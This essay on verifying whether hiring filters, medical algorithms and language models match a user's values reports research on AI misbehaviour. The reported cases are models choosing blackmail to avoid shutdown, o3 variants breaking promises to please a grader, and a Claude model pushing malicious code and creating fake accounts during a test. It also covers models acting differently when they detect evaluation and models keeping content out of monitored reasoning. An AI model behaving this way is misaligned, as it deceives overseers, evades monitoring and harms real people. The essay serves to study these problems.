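Many American hospitals use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex health needs for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one such algorithm and found that it predicted how much patients would cost rather than how ill they would be.

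The researchers had records from a large hospital on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. The records included the insurance data that went into the algorithm, the scores that came out, and the patients' later diagnoses, test results and costs. The researchers also knew what the algorithm's makers had trained it to predict. They could find the racial gap by comparing the health of Black and White patients who had the same score, without following how the algorithm calculated each score.

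The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm did not use race, but among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, possibly because they faced more barriers to care or had less trust in doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore made them look healthier than they were.

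The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained new algorithms on the hospital's data with different targets. When the target was cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group were Black. When it was the number of active chronic conditions, 26.7% were. The original algorithm's maker confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

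Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health in each band.

Whether the algorithm conflicted with a hospital's values depended on what the hospital wanted. Obermeyer and colleagues call predicting cost a reasonable choice, since the programme was partly meant to save money. In their experiments, the patients rated highest by the cost-based algorithm accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for those rated highest by the algorithm that predicted illness. A hospital that cared only about finding expensive patients would have preferred the cost-based algorithm, but cost was the wrong target for a hospital that wanted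 to help the sickest.

### Changing only the name

Economists have long tested human employers by changing only the name on a résumé, and researchers now do the same with language models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The task was to decide whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview.

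GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, answered yes for White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names, a somewhat larger gap than the 1.6 points economists had found at 108 large American companies. The other 13 models, all from 2024 or later, either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. The pattern for gender was similar, with GPT-3.5 Turbo favouring men and most later models favouring women. The study included only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that generation as a whole. But it shows that a manager who has heard only that hiring algorithms favour White men could be wrong about which way her own algorithm is biased.

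The average gap also doesn't show how often a model gave the two applicants different answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. Every later model did so in at least 547 pairs, including the models with no significant gap. Some of these differences may be random. But if Hallie thinks a name should never decide who gets an interview, a model's choices can conflict with her values even when the differences cancel out in the group averages.

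Results from 2025 also differ, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026). It cites one study in which a GPT model gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. In another, by Karvonen and Marks, models given realistic context favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points.

In their own experiment, they made a male and a female version of each of 2,484 résumés. The two versions had the same work history but differed in titles, pronouns and descriptions as well as names, with words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions got higher estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

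When the descriptions were the same, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models for the ordinary role, but in only one of four for the senior role. Much of the gap therefore came from the descriptions, and a test that changed only the names would have missed that part. Salaries also need a separate test, since a model that selects women for interviews more often may still recommend paying them less.

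### What one conflict shows

Suppose Hallie changes only the name on a résumé and the filter reverses its decision every time she repeats the test. If she thinks names should make no difference, that one résumé proves that the filter's choices don't fully match her values. Showing a mismatch in outcomes usually takes more evidence, because one poor shortlist could be bad luck. She also has to rule out explanations for the pattern that she would consider acceptable. For example, Jobindex's recommender listed women less often than men, but part of the gap may have come from differences in their occupations.

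Finding no conflict proves much less than finding one. An auditor who compared only costs would have found little wrong with the health algorithm, because at the median score Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The bias audits that New York City requires compare selection rates by sex and race, so they wouldn't reveal a penalty for career breaks unless the penalty also changed those rates.

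In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models for racial and gender bias by making 40,726 requests that varied only the names in job applications, loan applications and descriptions of emergency patients. None of their 36 main comparisons showed a difference after they adjusted for the number of comparisons. This is good evidence against large effects of names in those tests, but they warn against treating it as proof that the models are fair. The tests may have missed smaller effects, and race or gender might matter more when something other than a name reveals it. The models also usually recognised the most obvious tests as tests.

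The researchers did find that list order affected the rankings. When a model ranked four candidates, the one listed first gained 0.11 places on average, which is at least comparable to the largest effect they measured for race or gender. Hardly anyone thinks a person deserves a job for being first on a list. Even setting aside the formal limits of testing, finding no problem with one feature is weak evidence that there is none with the others.

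### Records that users don't have

These discoveries depended on records or access that few users have. Hallie could not have linked thousands of patients' scores to their blood tests, and a doctor who saw only the names of the patients the algorithm selected would not have known which sicker patients it had left out. Name experiments are easier for outsiders, but they require permission to submit thousands of invented applications, which a vendor may not give.

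Job applicants usually know even less. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its AI hiring tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Rejections that fast suggest that nobody read the applications, but they don't show what counted against him. Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers control whom they reject.

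A federal judge dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the case continue on a theory of disparate impact, under which a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. Mobley can therefore rely on the software's effects without proving intent. In May 2025 the court provisionally let other applicants aged 40 or over join an age claim, and more than 15,000 have. The court refused Workday an immediate appeal in July 2026, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In September the plaintiffs asked the judge to certify the case as a class action, which could cover millions of applicants.

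Workday opposed that request on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and the court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. It also says that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age. If Workday is right, more than three years of litigation have not produced the records needed to test the age claim.

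Hallie at least knows which filter she used. If the vendor lets her resubmit résumés, she could take a rejected applicant with six years of work and a two-year break, and remove the break by making the career start two years later, although this might make the applicant look younger. Filling the break with work would be a mistake, because she might reasonably value the extra experience. If the filter now accepts the résumé, she has probably found a conflict. If it doesn't, the filter may still penalise breaks in closer cases.

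### One patient's priorities

A conversation with a patient can reveal some conflicts of values that don't show up in any average. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for cancer patients. In *Computer knows best?* (2019), the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argues that systems like this could undermine shared decision-making, in which doctors and patients choose a treatment together. She thinks medicine could return to paternalism, with a computer deciding what is best for the patient, if the value judgements behind the recommendations are fixed and hidden.

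Suppose a system ranks one drug first because patients who take it live 30 months on average, compared with 27 on the alternative. The first drug often causes lasting numbness in the fingers. If 95 patients in 100 would accept that risk for three more months, a survey would make the ranking look excellent. But the ranking may be the wrong way round for a violinist who cares most about playing. Her doctor could discover this by telling her about the numbness and asking what she would give up to avoid it.

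Even if the ranking is only advice, the violinist may not think to choose the other drug when she and her doctor take the ranking as a medical fact and don't realise that it puts length of life ahead of everything else.

McDougall also sees an opportunity to build "value-flexible" systems that respond to each patient's goals and help doctors discuss them. The violinist could enter her priorities before such a system ranked the drugs, then change those entries and see whether the ranking changed.

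## Why passing tests does not verify a match of values

Suppose Hallie tests her filter for every bias she can think of and finds none. She has some evidence that the filter favours what she values, but she hasn't verified that it does. Verifying a claim takes evidence that rules out the alternatives, and filters with quite different priorities could have passed the same tests. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the evidence does not determine which of several claims is true.

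### Two filters with the same score

The vendor might have tested the filter on 300 applicants whom experts had already graded as skilled or unskilled. If every skilled applicant had a degree from an elite university and no unskilled applicant did, a filter that selects for skill would get all 300 right, and so would one that selects only for the degree. Hallie could tell which one she had bought only from a case where their results would differ, such as a skilled applicant without an elite degree.

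Testing 3,000 more applicants of the same sort wouldn't help, because both filters would get perfect scores again. One skilled applicant without the degree would distinguish the filters, but the vendor would have to think of including one.

A huge number of résumé filters can pass the same test. Suppose a résumé had only ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the applicant has an elite degree or has taken a career break. There would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible profiles. A filter accepts or rejects each of them, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible filters. A test on 300 different profiles settles 300 of the decisions and leaves the other 724 open, so 2⁷²⁴ filters would pass, a number with 218 digits.

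If the vendor picked the 300 profiles at random, the test would still probably catch a filter that often disagreed with Hallie, as the earlier limits on error rates suggest. But a filter that disagreed with her about just one of the 1,024 profiles would pass 71% of the time.

Hallie also can't prove that a single feature never matters by trying a few pairs of résumés. To show that a career break never changes the filter's decision, she would have to compare all 512 pairs of profiles that differ only in the break, because the filter might penalise breaks only in applicants who have no degree and live far from the office.

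### A driving test for values

In *Value Alignment Verification* (2021), Brown, Schneider and colleagues ask when a short test can verify that a robot's behaviour fits a person's values. They compare such a test to a driving test.

Their robot moves between states, such as the squares of a grid. A reward function represents the person's values by giving each state a number of points. A policy states how likely the robot is to take each action in each state. Let *A*(*s*) be the total points the robot can expect if it starts in state *s* and follows its policy, with later points counting for somewhat less. Let *B*(*s*) be the most that any policy could expect from the same start. The robot is "ε-value aligned" with the person if

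*B*(*s*) − *A*(*s*) ≤ ε for every state *s*.

Alignment is exact when ε is zero. In one of their grids, reaching the goal earns 50 points, each ordinary square takes away 1 and each water square takes away 50. A robot that walks two squares further than necessary loses about 2 points, so it is aligned if the person will accept a loss of 3, but not exactly aligned. A robot that wades through the water from just one starting square could fail even if it does perfectly from all the others, because the condition must hold in every state, not just on average.

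Suppose someone watches the robot walk straight to the goal and avoid the water every time. The person's own reward function would explain this behaviour, and so would the same function with every number doubled, which is a harmless difference. But a function that gives every square zero points would also explain it, because it makes every route equally good. A robot with that function has no reason to keep avoiding the water.

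Brown and colleagues use the term "consistent reward set" for all the reward functions under which the observed policy is among the best, an idea from earlier work by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. A robot's reward function can belong to this set even though the robot isn't aligned. For example, the zero function always belongs to it, because every policy is equally good under that function. To verify exact alignment, a tester has to show that every policy that is best under the robot's reward function is also best under the person's.

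Brown and colleagues prove that if a tester can only put a robot in various states and see what it does, and knows nothing else about it, no finite number of observations can verify exact alignment. Their proof uses a robot that moves at random. If one move in four is right, this robot will pass ten tests in a row about once in a million attempts. A robot that is nearly always right would pass far more often.

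This result depends on the robot choosing partly at random. If Hallie's filter always gave the same answer to the same résumé, and only 1,024 résumés were possible, she could verify its choices by testing it on every résumé. Real résumés are far too varied for that, and language models often give different answers to the same question.

### What a tester has to assume

Verification becomes possible, and sometimes very quick, if the tester can assume more about the robot. On the grid with the water, Brown and colleagues need only two questions: whether the robot would rather reach the goal than cross more ordinary squares, and whether it would rather cross ordinary squares than water. A robot that meets their assumptions and answers both correctly is exactly aligned on that grid.

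A similar test could work for a simple filter. Suppose the filter gives points for each year of experience and subtracts a fixed number for a career break. Hallie has it compare an applicant who has five years' experience and a break with one who has four years and no break. If it ranks the first higher, the penalty for a break is worth less than a year of experience. The penalty is the same for everyone, so this result holds for every applicant. If the two applicants' experience differed by only a month, the same test could show that the penalty was worth less than a month of experience.

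One assumption behind such tests is that the agent is rational, meaning that it always picks an option that is best by some fixed reward function. This assumption allows an answer about one case to carry over to others. Without it, the filter could treat breaks leniently in Hallie's comparison and harshly everywhere else.

Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the tester also knows. Hallie's question about breaks would prove much less if the penalty were larger for women, or if the filter also gave points for some other difference between her two applicants that she hadn't thought to list. The features can be complicated, and Brown and colleagues point out that a neural network could learn them, but the tester still needs to know them too.

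The tester also has to be able to ask for the agent's preferences and get answers that reflect how it acts. This is easy with a filter that scores every applicant, since the preferred applicant is the one with the higher score, but harder with a language model, which may describe what it would do and then do something else.

A handful of tests can verify a great deal about an agent if the tester knows what kind of agent it is. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially designed environments are enough to verify ε-alignment across an infinite family of environments, provided that the agent is rational, the same reward function applies throughout and the tester can see the agent's whole policy in both test environments. Even thousands of tests may not be enough if the tester knows nothing about what kind of agent it is.

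### When the test looks like a test

An AI model can behave differently when there are signs that someone is testing it, such as the way a question is worded. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Similarly, a restaurant owner who recognises the food inspector can clean the kitchen only on inspection days. But the model need not be trying to deceive anyone. It might have learned to be careful with questions in a certain format, and testers might use that format.

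Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about tests of models that may behave in this way. It concerns behavioural tests, which look only at a model's responses to a finite set of inputs, and it has three assumptions:

1. The tester sees only a finite set of the interactions the model could have.
2. The possible models include some whose behaviour depends on signs of testing.
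3. Two of the possible models behave identically in every interaction the tester sees and differently in some others.

The test therefore cannot distinguish those two models. The chance of any set of test results depends on how the tester behaves, what signs of testing are present and how the model responds to them. These are the same for both models, so every possible set of results is equally likely from either, and no analysis of the results can do better than guessing which model was tested.

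Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. One always avoids the lava. The other avoids it where there are plenty of guardrails and takes shortcuts elsewhere. All the test layouts have guardrails, but only half of the later layouts do.

| | Failures in 100,000 test runs | Failures in 100,000 later runs |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids lava everywhere | 9 | 24 |
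| Relies on guardrails | 8 | 48,381 |

The theorem depends almost entirely on its third assumption, that the two models behave identically wherever the tester looks. Given that assumption, it is unsurprising that the tester can't distinguish them. The skill filter and the degree filter already satisfy the assumption, and neither reacts to signs of testing.

Evaluation awareness makes the problem harder to fix. The vendor can distinguish the skill filter from the degree filter by adding a skilled applicant without a degree to the test. But a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test will also behave well on any new case that still looks like a test. The tester has to change how the test looks as well as its content.

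A further result in the same work shows how much this could help. The easier it is to tell from a model's surroundings whether it is being tested, the more its behaviour can differ between tests and ordinary use. Suppose half of all conversations are tests, and the best guesser could correctly say whether a conversation is a test only 55% of the time. Then no response can be more than about 10 percentage points likelier in one setting than in the other. Even within this limit, a model could reveal a customer's password in one ordinary conversation in ten and never do so in a test.

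Tests find failures and measure how a model behaves under the conditions they cover. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that tests are useless, that well-behaved models are deceptive, or that verification is impossible for every kind of system. If a system were too simple to respond to signs of testing, its behaviour might be enough to identify what it does. The theorem also covers only evidence from behaviour, so it leaves open what an auditor with access to the internals could learn.

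### What researchers have found in current models

Developers can make a test less informative by training a model on cases similar to those it contains. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a test in which Anthropic's models face fictional dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. Examples that only showed good behaviour reduced misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%.

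But training on cases like the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Training on examples in which the assistant advised users facing ethical dilemmas improved the score by a similar amount with about 28 times less text, and the resulting model also did better in a broader assessment. Two models could therefore have similar scores on the blackmail test and behave differently elsewhere. If Hallie's vendor shows her a good audit, she should ask whether the vendor adjusted the filter using cases like the ones in the audit.

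Developers often train models with an automatic grader that scores their responses. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what the developers want will behave like one that does whatever the grader rewards, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them. To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, made copies of a model and trained them further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

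Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The researchers tested early and late versions from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

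The late version mostly did what the documents said the grader wanted, even against the leadership's wishes. Someone who saw it keep its promises in 91% of cases, without knowing about the documents, could easily have concluded that it valued honesty. The versions in this experiment are not the o3 that OpenAI released, so the figures can't be applied to that model. The experiment does show that training can unintentionally make a model's honesty depend on what it has learned about its grader.

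The method relies on more than outside knowledge, because the researchers had to retrain the model. They could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but they worried that a capable model would recognise this as a test. When Højmark and colleagues tried stating it, some models did recognise the test, including one that identified the stated preference as a trap and sided with the leadership.

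Evaluation awareness can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI found no real-world harm.

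In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations. The model often gave bad arguments that its targets were just part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A tester who relied on those answers would have badly misjudged how the model acts, which is the difficulty with asking a language model for its preferences.

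Newer Claude models behaved better, but their output also more often included statements that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The disagreement illustrates underdetermination, since both explanations predict fewer attacks in a test.

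Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for imaginary ones is dangerous even if it would not harm anyone it recognised as real. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model has noticed the test, because nobody knows how it would have behaved if it hadn't.

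Developers have begun to measure how often models notice that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit conversations, Anthropic's reviewers found signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount the audit.

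### Whether simplicity can settle it

Almost all of the 2⁷²⁴ filters that fit the vendor's test accept and reject the untested profiles in no particular pattern, and nobody would expect a vendor to build one like that. Similarly, infinitely many curves fit a set of points, and scientists reasonably prefer a smooth one. Perhaps Hallie can likewise assume that her filter follows the simplest rule that fits the test.

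This rules out most of the alternatives, but not the ones Hallie should worry about. "Select for the degree" is as simple a rule as "select for skill". It may be easier for a program to learn, because a degree appears on one line of a résumé, whereas skill has to be inferred from the whole document. Højmark and colleagues mention a real case of this kind, in which a program for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray.

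The simplicity argument might be more reassuring about evaluation awareness, since behaving well everywhere seems simpler than behaving well only in tests. Santos-Grueiro replies that ordinary training methods can produce a language model whose behaviour depends on signs of testing, and reports making one deliberately. That model shows only that such models are possible. The results from o3 are better evidence that training can produce something similar by accident.

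Knowing how an algorithm was made can help more than relying on simplicity. If Hallie learns that the filter never receives the name of an applicant's university, she can rule out the simplest version of the degree filter, though the filter might still guess the university from other details. For a language model, she may need to know much of its training history. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about how they were meant to behave, and later trained them on examples. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values because they had been given different documents earlier, so knowing only the final stage of training would not have revealed the difference.

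### Settling for a high probability

Hallie might answer that she doesn't need proof that her filter matches her values, only a test that makes a match very likely. She can't prove that her colleagues share her values either, and she works with them happily because they probably do.

She is right not to demand proof, but a passed test may raise the probability less than she thinks. Suppose she starts out 70% confident that the filter selects for skill and 30% confident that it selects for the degree. Either filter was certain to get all 300 applicants right, so she should still be 70% confident after the test. If the vendor then adds one skilled applicant without a degree and the filter accepts him, she can rule out the degree filter.

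Tests are similarly limited when models may notice that they are being tested. Suppose that of the models a company might buy, 50% share its values, 45% conflict with them openly and 5% conflict with them only outside tests. If the openly conflicting models always fail and the rest always pass, a pass raises the chance of a match from 50% to 91%. That is a big improvement and would be enough for many purposes, but repeating the test or adding more cases that look like tests will not raise the chance any further.

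By the earlier break-even formula, 91% is enough if the harm from a mismatch would be less than about ten times the benefit of a match. A company could reasonably use such a model to draft job advertisements. It should get more evidence before letting the model reject applicants without review, since a mismatch could then affect thousands of people before anyone noticed.

Nobody really knows the 5% in this example, and the answer depends heavily on it. If it were 25%, with 25% in open conflict, a pass would raise the chance of a match only to 67%. Hallie's confidence in her colleagues rests on long experience of people and on having seen them when they thought nobody was checking. She has much less such experience with a model released last month.

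### Who marks the test

Every test of values needs an answer key. For a driving test, the authorities can write down most of the rules in advance. Hallie's answer key would be her own decisions about a set of résumés, and she may not be able to state the values behind them.

Brown and colleagues call values implicit when a person can compare options but can't write down a reward function. For such cases, they propose a program that asks the person to choose between pairs of options, estimates the person's values from those choices, and then writes a test for other agents. They tried it on simulated driving. When a computer with a known reward function played the person, the best tests separated aligned from misaligned agents perfectly, and one of them needed only six questions out of the 100 preferences collected. In a first pilot study with real people's choices, the resulting test was 72%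 accurate. The pilot was small, but the drop suggests that estimating a person's values may be harder than testing agents against them.

Hallie's key may also contain mistakes by her own standards. Suppose that when she is tired, she marks down applicants for career breaks, and this affects 15 of the 300 résumés. A filter that followed the values she accepts on reflection would score 95% against the key, while one that also copied her lapses would score 100%. She would probably choose the filter that copied her lapses.

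A manager testing a résumé filter could ask two other managers to grade the résumés as well and use the majority's decisions as the answer key. But suppose each of the three would reject a different one of three applicants and accept the other two. The majority then accepts all three, so a filter that matches the key perfectly disagrees with each manager about one applicant.

If an AI model grades the tests, its judgement also needs to be verified. Kutasov and colleagues used the model that scored responses in Claude's training to choose examples of good behaviour in their dilemmas. This worked less well than simply checking that the assistant had not taken the unethical option. They think the scoring model was bad at judging how to behave in those situations. If a grader misjudges some situations, a model that has learned what the grader rewards will score higher on them than a model that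 does the right thing.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath has argued that moral judgement lacks the kind of independent check that weather forecasts have. People seem able to assess someone's moral judgement only by comparing it with their own, which may be wrong in the same way. There is therefore no agreed method for choosing who should decide the correct answers on a test of values.

Hallie's task is a little easier because she wants the filter to match her own values, correct or not, so she doesn't need a moral expert. But she does need to know what she would accept on reflection, and grading may change her mind about that. She could grade the same 300 résumés again a month later without looking at her first answers. If she changes her mind about 20 of them, a filter that matched all her first answers will disagree with 20 of her new ones, and she will have to decide which set the filter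 should match.

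## What explanations and inspection of the internals add

Hallie might hope to skip most of this testing by looking inside the filter. The theorem that no finite test can distinguish certain models covers only behavioural evidence, so inspecting the internals might still establish whether the filter matches her values. Looking inside could mean reading a model simple enough to follow, getting an explanation after the fact, reading the reasoning a language model writes out, or examining a network's internal activity.

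### Models simple enough to read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. One of her examples is a set of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS.

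A judge who reads the rules can see that sex alone decides the prediction for a 19-year-old with no record. She can also be certain that there are no exceptions, because the rules are the whole model. Test cases could make her certain of that only if they covered every possible defendant.

But the rules don't show whether police arrest some groups more readily than others for the same conduct. The health algorithm that predicted cost would also have had the same fault even if it had been simple enough to read. Readable models also need structured inputs. Rudin's rules use three facts about a person, whereas Hallie's applicants send pages of text that something must first turn into facts. If a language model does this, part of the process is opaque again.

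### Explanations produced afterwards

When a model is too large to read, developers can use a second program to explain its outputs. Some estimate how much each feature of an input contributed to the result, and others highlight the parts of an image that mattered most. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does. Schuster and Boge (2025) point out in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that many explanation methods observe only the model's outputs, not its internals. Their explanations may therefore reflect correlations in the data or quirks of the method.

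Faithfulness also conflicts with simplicity, since the most faithful explanation would be a complete description of the model, which nobody could follow. Suppose Hallie's filter deducts four points for a career break only if the applicant has no degree. If half the applicants with breaks have degrees, it would be accurate to summarize this as an average deduction of two points for a break, even though each of these applicants loses either four points or none.

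Usually nobody has a correct explanation to compare with the one the program gives. Schuster and Boge suggest checking first that a method gives consistent explanations in similar cases, and then that different methods agree. This is sensible, but they accept that methods can agree and all be wrong.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that a model's accuracy and the faithfulness of its explanation do not together show that the model works the way the world does. Researchers measure accuracy by comparing predictions with what happened, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison tests whether the model has found the causes of events, so even perfect scores on both can't show that it has.

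For example, a faithful explanation of the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk would show that asthma lowered the predicted risk. But anyone who concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia would be ignoring how differently hospitals treated these patients. Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, which scientists have to support with other evidence. They also agree with reliabilists that a good record can justify believing a prediction.

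Their argument limits what Hallie can learn about applicants more than what she can learn about her filter. If a faithful explanation shows that an accurate filter marks people down for career breaks, she can't conclude that breaks make people worse at the job, because managers may instead be giving returning workers duller tasks. She can still conclude that the filter penalises breaks, which is enough to show that it conflicts with her values.

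### "With this change you would have been accepted"

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a rejected applicant might learn that one more internship would have got her an interview. A program can find such a change using only inputs and outputs, by altering the application until the decision changes. Anyone who can submit the altered application can check the explanation's faithfulness by seeing whether the decision changes.

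Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish using counterfactual explanations to get a better decision next time from using them to contest a past one. A rejected job applicant who learns that an internship would have got her an interview can use that to improve her next application. Learning that she would have got an interview if she had been white doesn't help her do that, but it gives her strong grounds for complaint. To contest a decision, in their sense, she needs enough evidence of a possible error to trigger a review, but not proof that the decision was wrong.

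But many counterfactuals can be true at once. In one of their examples, Kenji would have been hired with one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. A company that wants to avoid complaints could tell him only about the experience. Checking everything he might object to also takes many tests, because some features might change the outcome only in combination. A model might reject a Black woman and accept her if she were a white man, but still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different. With three such features there are seven combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

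Some errors are hard to find with counterfactual explanations. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its record of her debts is out of date. Most counterfactuals about her application would not reveal the mistake, but showing her the record would. In another case, a model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets tend to be low in iron, which can cause fatigue, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, which tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" helps him only if he, or someone advising him, knows why the usual pattern doesn't apply.

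Huang and Grote therefore want people to be able to submit their own altered applications, with help from a case worker. They would limit the number of attempts, because unlimited attempts could let someone copy the model or extract private information. An applicant who suspects that her career break counted against her could test that first. The proposal would be less helpful to someone with no idea what counted against them.

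### What European law grants

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people contest certain decisions that companies fully automate. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the EU Court of Justice considered what explanation they can demand. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of a poor result in an automated credit check.

The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the credit agency had used the personal data to reach its result. Sending a complex formula would not be enough, but a counterfactual explanation of how far different data would have changed the result could be. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the agency's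 interest in secrecy. A vendor therefore can't refuse to explain its filter just by calling the filter's workings a business secret.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers some decisions that a person makes using an algorithm's output. When an employer uses a high-risk system, such as recruitment software, a seriously affected applicant can ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems. Because the right covers only those systems, a delay could leave applicants unable to use it after August 2026.

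Neither provision entitles an applicant to inspect a model's internals. Both are closer to giving her outside knowledge of her own case.

### Reasoning that a model writes out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by a large group of AI researchers, called this a unique opportunity for safety, because people or other models can read the reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour. It also warned that the opportunity might not last. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over their written reasoning. That was reassuring, because such models can't easily keep things out of it.

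Nine months later, on 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening. Some were weakening faster than the institute had expected, according to the accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026).

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use, and still considers monitoring useful.

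The trend may well continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

Written reasoning is most informative when a model can't reach its answer without it, because the important steps then have to appear in the text. A language model that screens résumés doesn't need long reasoning to reject someone for a career break, so it could write three paragraphs about the applicant's programming experience and never mention the break. Hallie could check for this by removing the break from the résumé and running the model several more times. If the decision reliably changes, the written reasoning left out a deciding factor.

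### An audit with and without the training data

Researchers have built tools to interpret the numbers that make up a network's internal activity. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the activity down into "features", each of which tends to be active on text about a particular subject. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors with such tools could find an objective that other researchers had planted in a language model (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*).

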